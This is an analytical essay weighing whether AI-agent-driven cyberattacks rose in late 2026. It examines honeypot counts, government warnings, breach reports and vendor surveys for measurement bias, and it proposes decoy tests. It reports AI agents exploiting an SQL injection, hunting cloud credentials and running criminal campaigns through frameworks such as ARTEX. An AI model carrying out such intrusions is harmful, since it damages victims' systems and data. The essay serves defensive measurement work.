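The number of AI attacks that somebody reports in a given period is roughly

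reported AI attacks = A × p × d × c

where A is the number of attacks of all kinds, p is the share that agents run, d is the share of those that somebody notices, and c is the share of the noticed ones that investigators attribute to AI. (The formula leaves out scripts and people mistaken for agents.) Suppose reports rise from 20 to 90, a factor of 4.5. If attacks of all kinds grew by half, victims noticed half as many again, and investigators became twice as likely to recognise an agent, the factors multiply to 1.5 × 1.5 × 2 = 4.5. Agents' share of attacks would not have changed at all.

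Changes to a sensor can also distort a trend. hrbrmstr, whose decoys handed out bait cloud keys, had recently reconfigured them to run deliberate deceptions because recording background noise was "increasingly of little value". Counts from before and after that change are not comparable.

### Amazon's ninefold rise

Amazon's figure comes from MadPot, its network of decoys. According to Faisal, attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. 林, citing The Register, gives 689,000 for the first quarter, which only lowers the rise from 812% to 800%.

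Both figures count attacks on AI software, so they could be entirely accurate without a single agent among the attackers.

Amazon also reported that attempts against other technologies, such as web applications and connected devices, rose by only about 80%, according to Estadão's *Ciberataques contra IAs aumentaram 800% em 2026, diz pesquisa*. The ratio of attempts against AI software to other attempts therefore rose about fivefold (9 / 1.8). A general expansion of MadPot can't explain this gap, because it would have raised both counts, but an expansion limited to AI decoys could. If Amazon had run 1,000 AI decoys in the first quarter and 3,000 in the third, for example, attempts per decoy would have risen threefold instead of ninefold.

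New flaws probably explain part of the rise too. More than 70% of the exploits aimed at AI software in 2026 were new to Amazon's data, and Estadão reports that nearly half targeted flaws disclosed that year. Each newly disclosed flaw gives existing scripts something else to try and adds to what Amazon can count.

MadPot's daily interactions have grown twentyfold in three years. Rama (2023) reported about 100 million a day. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, later reported more than 750 million, and Antipov reports about two billion. This growth must reflect some mixture of more attackers and a larger or more attractive network. In a 2025 post, AWS also described adding hundreds of detections and imitated services to MadPot, which changed what the sensors could recognise. The same post showed exploit attempts falling worldwide.

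MadPot records two billion interactions a day, or about 184 billion a quarter. The 6.2 million attempts against AI software are about 34 of every million interactions. Even if agents had made all of them, those attempts would be a tiny part of the network's traffic. The number of exploit attempts of all kinds would be a fairer denominator, because most interactions are trivial contacts.

Amazon's best evidence of a real rise has received less attention than the 800%. The median time before the first exploit attempt on a new AI decoy fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. Adding more decoys does not shorten the wait at any one of them, so this measure avoids the main problem with the total. If attempts arrive at random at a steady rate, the median wait is

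ln 2 / (attempts per hour),

and a fall from 1,170 minutes to 107 implies about eleven times as many attempts per decoy. The calculation is rough, since Amazon's 2026 decoys may imitate more popular products than its 2024 ones did. But attacks on AI software very likely did increase a lot.

The record of 87 seconds is less informative, because ordinary scanning is that fast. AWS had already reported, when MadPot was much smaller, that visitors discover its new sensors within 90 seconds.

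The 800% figure also has commercial uses. Amazon published it around its annual cloud conference, re:Invent. *AI 시스템 겨냥한 해킹 800% 급증···보안산업 새 성장 동력 부상* (김, 2026) presents the reported increase as a new source of growth for the security industry.

Amazon's direct evidence of agents comes from different captures. CJ Moses, writing on the AWS Security Blog, describes requests that agents running on the ARTEX attack framework sent to MadPot between 3 October and 5 November 2026. The requests included the agents' working memory from criminal campaigns, and that kind of material justifies a "documented" grade. One month of captures can't show a trend by itself, but a weekly count of such sessions, divided by all sessions on the same sensors, would be much better evidence about agents than the 800% rise.

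### "A marked rise" in Britain

On 24 November 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government agency that helps organisations defend their computers, published a post titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. In it, three NCSC officials reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks", meaning harnesses that were built for authorised security testing and that criminals have adopted.

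The officials were counting incidents reported by victims in several sectors, but they gave no number. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes attackers quickly finding and trying to exploit weaknesses, none of them new, in everything a victim has connected to the internet. The officials attributed the change to the frameworks, together with cheap open models and illegal resale of access to commercial ones.

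Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC identified ARTEX as the main framework and named five others: Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon. Naming specific tools suggests that investigators had evidence beyond the speed of the attacks. The strength of that evidence depends on whether they found the tools' files and logs or inferred the tools from traffic patterns.

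The NCSC also considers these frameworks noisy and easy to detect. Victims are more likely to notice noisy attacks, so agents are probably overrepresented among reported incidents.

The NCSC's report of a "marked rise" came soon after reports of no general rise. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that no comparable rise in cyberattacks had appeared. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not observed a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated its marked rise back to September.

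The statements can all be true, because the first two concern attacks in general and the third concerns only attacks that use AI. Suppose British organisations suffer 100 serious attacks a month, and agents run five of them in August and 20 in November. Agentic attacks have quadrupled but the total hasn't changed, as could happen if attackers only switched tools. Investigations also take time, so victims of September's attacks may not have known until November how they had been attacked.

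Publicity is a third possible explanation. Martin writes that the FBI had issued an alert about ARTEX, and that the tool was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission. After news like that, investigators know which traces to look for, so they might label some attacks agentic that they would have attributed to ordinary automation in August.

An older British series of incident counts could help distinguish between these explanations. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that nationally significant incidents stayed at about four a week between October 2025 and spring 2026. If the autumn 2026 figure is still about four, either agents have replaced other methods in serious attacks or they are mostly causing smaller incidents.

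The NCSC issued another warning on 1 December, this time based on test results. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute. This is strong evidence of what agents can do and a good reason to expect more attacks, but it does not measure how many attacks are happening.

Commercial motives are less of a concern with the NCSC, which does not sell defences. Its message that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of these attacks isn't sensational either. Outsiders can't repeat its count, which is a bigger problem. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) explains that the agency's formal assessments combine classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources. These give the NCSC information about targeted attacks that no honeypot provides,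 but readers have to take its judgement largely on trust.

### Warnings from the FBI and figures from Japan

On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*. The warning does not measure whether such campaigns are increasing, and "AI-enabled" can include attacks in which a model only wrote the code or the phishing emails.

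Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*, from November 2026, reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven, or roughly an eightfold rise. If the reports are independent, chance can't explain a rise that large.

A rise in breach reports may not mean that attacks are rising. If an intruder breaks into a supplier that stores data for 300 companies, all 300 might report the same attack, adding 300 to the regulator's count. Companies can also file reports weeks after the breach.

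AI is suspected in many of the breaches, but the regulator's count doesn't show how many involved AI agents. The 830 reports are therefore good evidence that breach reports surged, but weak evidence about the cause. It would be much more useful to know how many separate intrusions led to those reports, and in how many of them investigators found a model's prompts or an attack framework.

### What companies count

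Security companies see many attacks, but only those that affect their clients or the people who ask them for help. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, describes a Reuters survey of 16 of these companies. They reported that breaches had increased by 30% to 100%, and they blamed AI. Some had so much work that they were turning victims away.

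The extra demand for help after breaches is probably real. Companies that sell this help gain from reports that breaches are increasing, but they lose money when they turn away clients. The increase in demand may be smaller than the survey suggests if companies counted requests for help, because a victim refused by two companies and accepted by a third could be counted three times. Even if breaches doubled, that would not show that agents caused the increase.

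Johnson quotes Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike, another security company, who said it was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly delegate decisions to agents. This is close to the definition of an agent used here, though the number of groups CrowdStrike finds depends partly on how many analysts are looking for them. CrowdStrike's widely quoted 89% rise in AI-enabled activity is harder to use as evidence of agentic attacks, because a group can be "AI-enabled" without letting a model choose any step of an attack.

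Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the prompts that users send to them. Its study of misuse covers 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators found the accounts, so the sample includes only users who were caught, on one company's service. Anthropic concludes that skill at coordinating the AI's work now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones better than technical skill does.

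Anthropic used what it learned to improve its detection of the most dangerous users. This is good practice, but it will make later figures on the severity of misuse hard to compare with earlier ones. Suppose 1,000 accounts misuse a service, 100 of them seriously, and the company catches and bans 20% of the serious accounts and 20% of the others. Serious cases make up 20 of its 200 bans, or 10%. If better detection then catches 60% of the serious accounts and still 20% of the others, serious cases make up 60 of 240 bans, or 25%. Misuse would appear to have become much more severe even though users' behavior hadn't changed.

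Opinion surveys are even weaker evidence. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that 87% of more than 1,500 security professionals were seeing more AI-driven threats. Few respondents could have known what was issuing the commands in a typical attack, and Darktrace sells defences against such threats. The 87% is also a share of respondents, so it doesn't show what share of attacks agents ran.

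Some commentators also cite general trends as evidence about AI. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points to Verizon's finding that attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. Agents may have contributed, but so may new flaws, slow patching and better scripts. The share could also rise without any extra exploitation, if other kinds of breach became less common. For example, if 20 breaches began with a software flaw each year while all other breaches fell from 80 to 45, the share would rise from 20% to 31%.

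### The best case for a rise, and for doubting it

The best argument that agentic attacks rose in late 2026 is that sources with different gaps in their evidence all suggest a rise. The NCSC hears from victims, CrowdStrike follows criminal groups, and Amazon's decoys captured the agents' working memory. The NCSC, the FBI and Amazon all describe the same framework, ARTEX, within a few months of each other. A rise would also make sense now because an attacker can combine a free framework with a cheap model and needs little skill to use them.

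At a conference in November, Loui described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the agent needed little human direction. The attacker chose the target and asked the agent to find a way in, without explaining how. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, a weakness that lets a visitor send commands to a website's database. If agents can do this with so little human effort, their use is probably growing.

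Doubts about the size of the rise are also reasonable. None of these sources publishes agents' share of attacks at two dates, and their views aren't independent, since a warning about ARTEX from one agency makes everyone else more likely to look for it. Palisade's near-zero counts up to December 2025 suggest that agents were rare among attackers that scan SSH servers in bulk, unless its decoys missed nearly all of them. Even a tenfold rise from such a low level could leave agents rare.

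But Palisade's counts can't refute a rise that began nine months after they end. Its decoys would also have missed the Argentine attack whenever it happened, because the attacker had chosen a particular victim. And attacks that make up a small share of traffic can still do a great deal of harm. Bloomberg's *Hackers Used AI to Breach 600 Firewalls in Weeks, Amazon Says* (2026) describes a campaign that used commercial AI tools to break into more than 600 firewalls in dozens of countries. Amazon thought the attackers were a small group or possibly one person. A single operator later did comparable damage in the PaperCut campaign.

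News coverage of dramatic cases can show that agents are attacking real companies, but not how often they do so compared with scripts and people. For example, *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the AI company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent that was looking for cloud credentials, while related attacks obtained such credentials at two other companies. Such incidents are news because an agent was involved. If agents ran 50 of a million intrusion attempts in a month, readers might hear about several of the 50 and very few of the rest.

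A real rise since September 2026 seems more likely than not. Its size is unknown, and so is agents' share of attacks after it.

### Honeypot results that would test the claims

No sensor operator appears to have published figures showing how agents' share of its traffic changed during 2026. The closest data is probably from the MCP decoy on OffSeq's threat feed, whose summary tracks tool calls over time but not agents. The decoy recorded 628 shell commands, 255 file reads and 248 searches of its store of secrets, so its owners may already have enough data to try separating agents from scripts.

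Each of the main claims predicts something that a suitable decoy could record.

| Claim | Result that would support it | Result that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI software rose about ninefold (Amazon) | A similar rise per decoy, on AI decoys that nobody changed during the year | A much smaller rise on those decoys |
| Agents caused that rise | A growing share of agent sessions on the same decoys | Mostly scripts repeating newly published exploits |
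| Agentic attacks rose from September (NCSC) | More agent sessions per decoy per day on business web applications than in the summer | No change, on sensors known to detect ARTEX |
| AI-enabled campaigns have targeted critical infrastructure since October (FBI) | Agent sessions on decoy industrial equipment in several countries | None on a large network of such decoys |
| AI contributed to the jump in breach reports (Japan) | A rise in agent sessions on Japanese decoys before or during October | No such rise, and most reports traced to a few suppliers |

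The weakening results would count against the last three claims only as far as they concern attackers who scan widely.

The sensors would not need many detections to confirm a very large rise. If two periods have the same number of working decoys and the same sensitivity, about a dozen independent detections across both periods give at least an 80% chance of distinguishing a ninefold rise from no change. The same chance of recognising a doubling requires about 70 detections, so a small network could easily miss a doubling.

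Owners of web decoys may be able to check for a rise using logs they already have. Because the NCSC considers the current frameworks noisy, an owner could run ARTEX and the five other named tools against an isolated copy of a decoy, record their request patterns, and search the year's logs for them. Applying the same rules to the whole year would remove the effect of growing publicity, and any match from before a framework existed would be a false alarm. The search would miss frameworks that nobody has named and operators who changed the default settings, so finding no rise would be weaker evidence than finding a clear rise in September.
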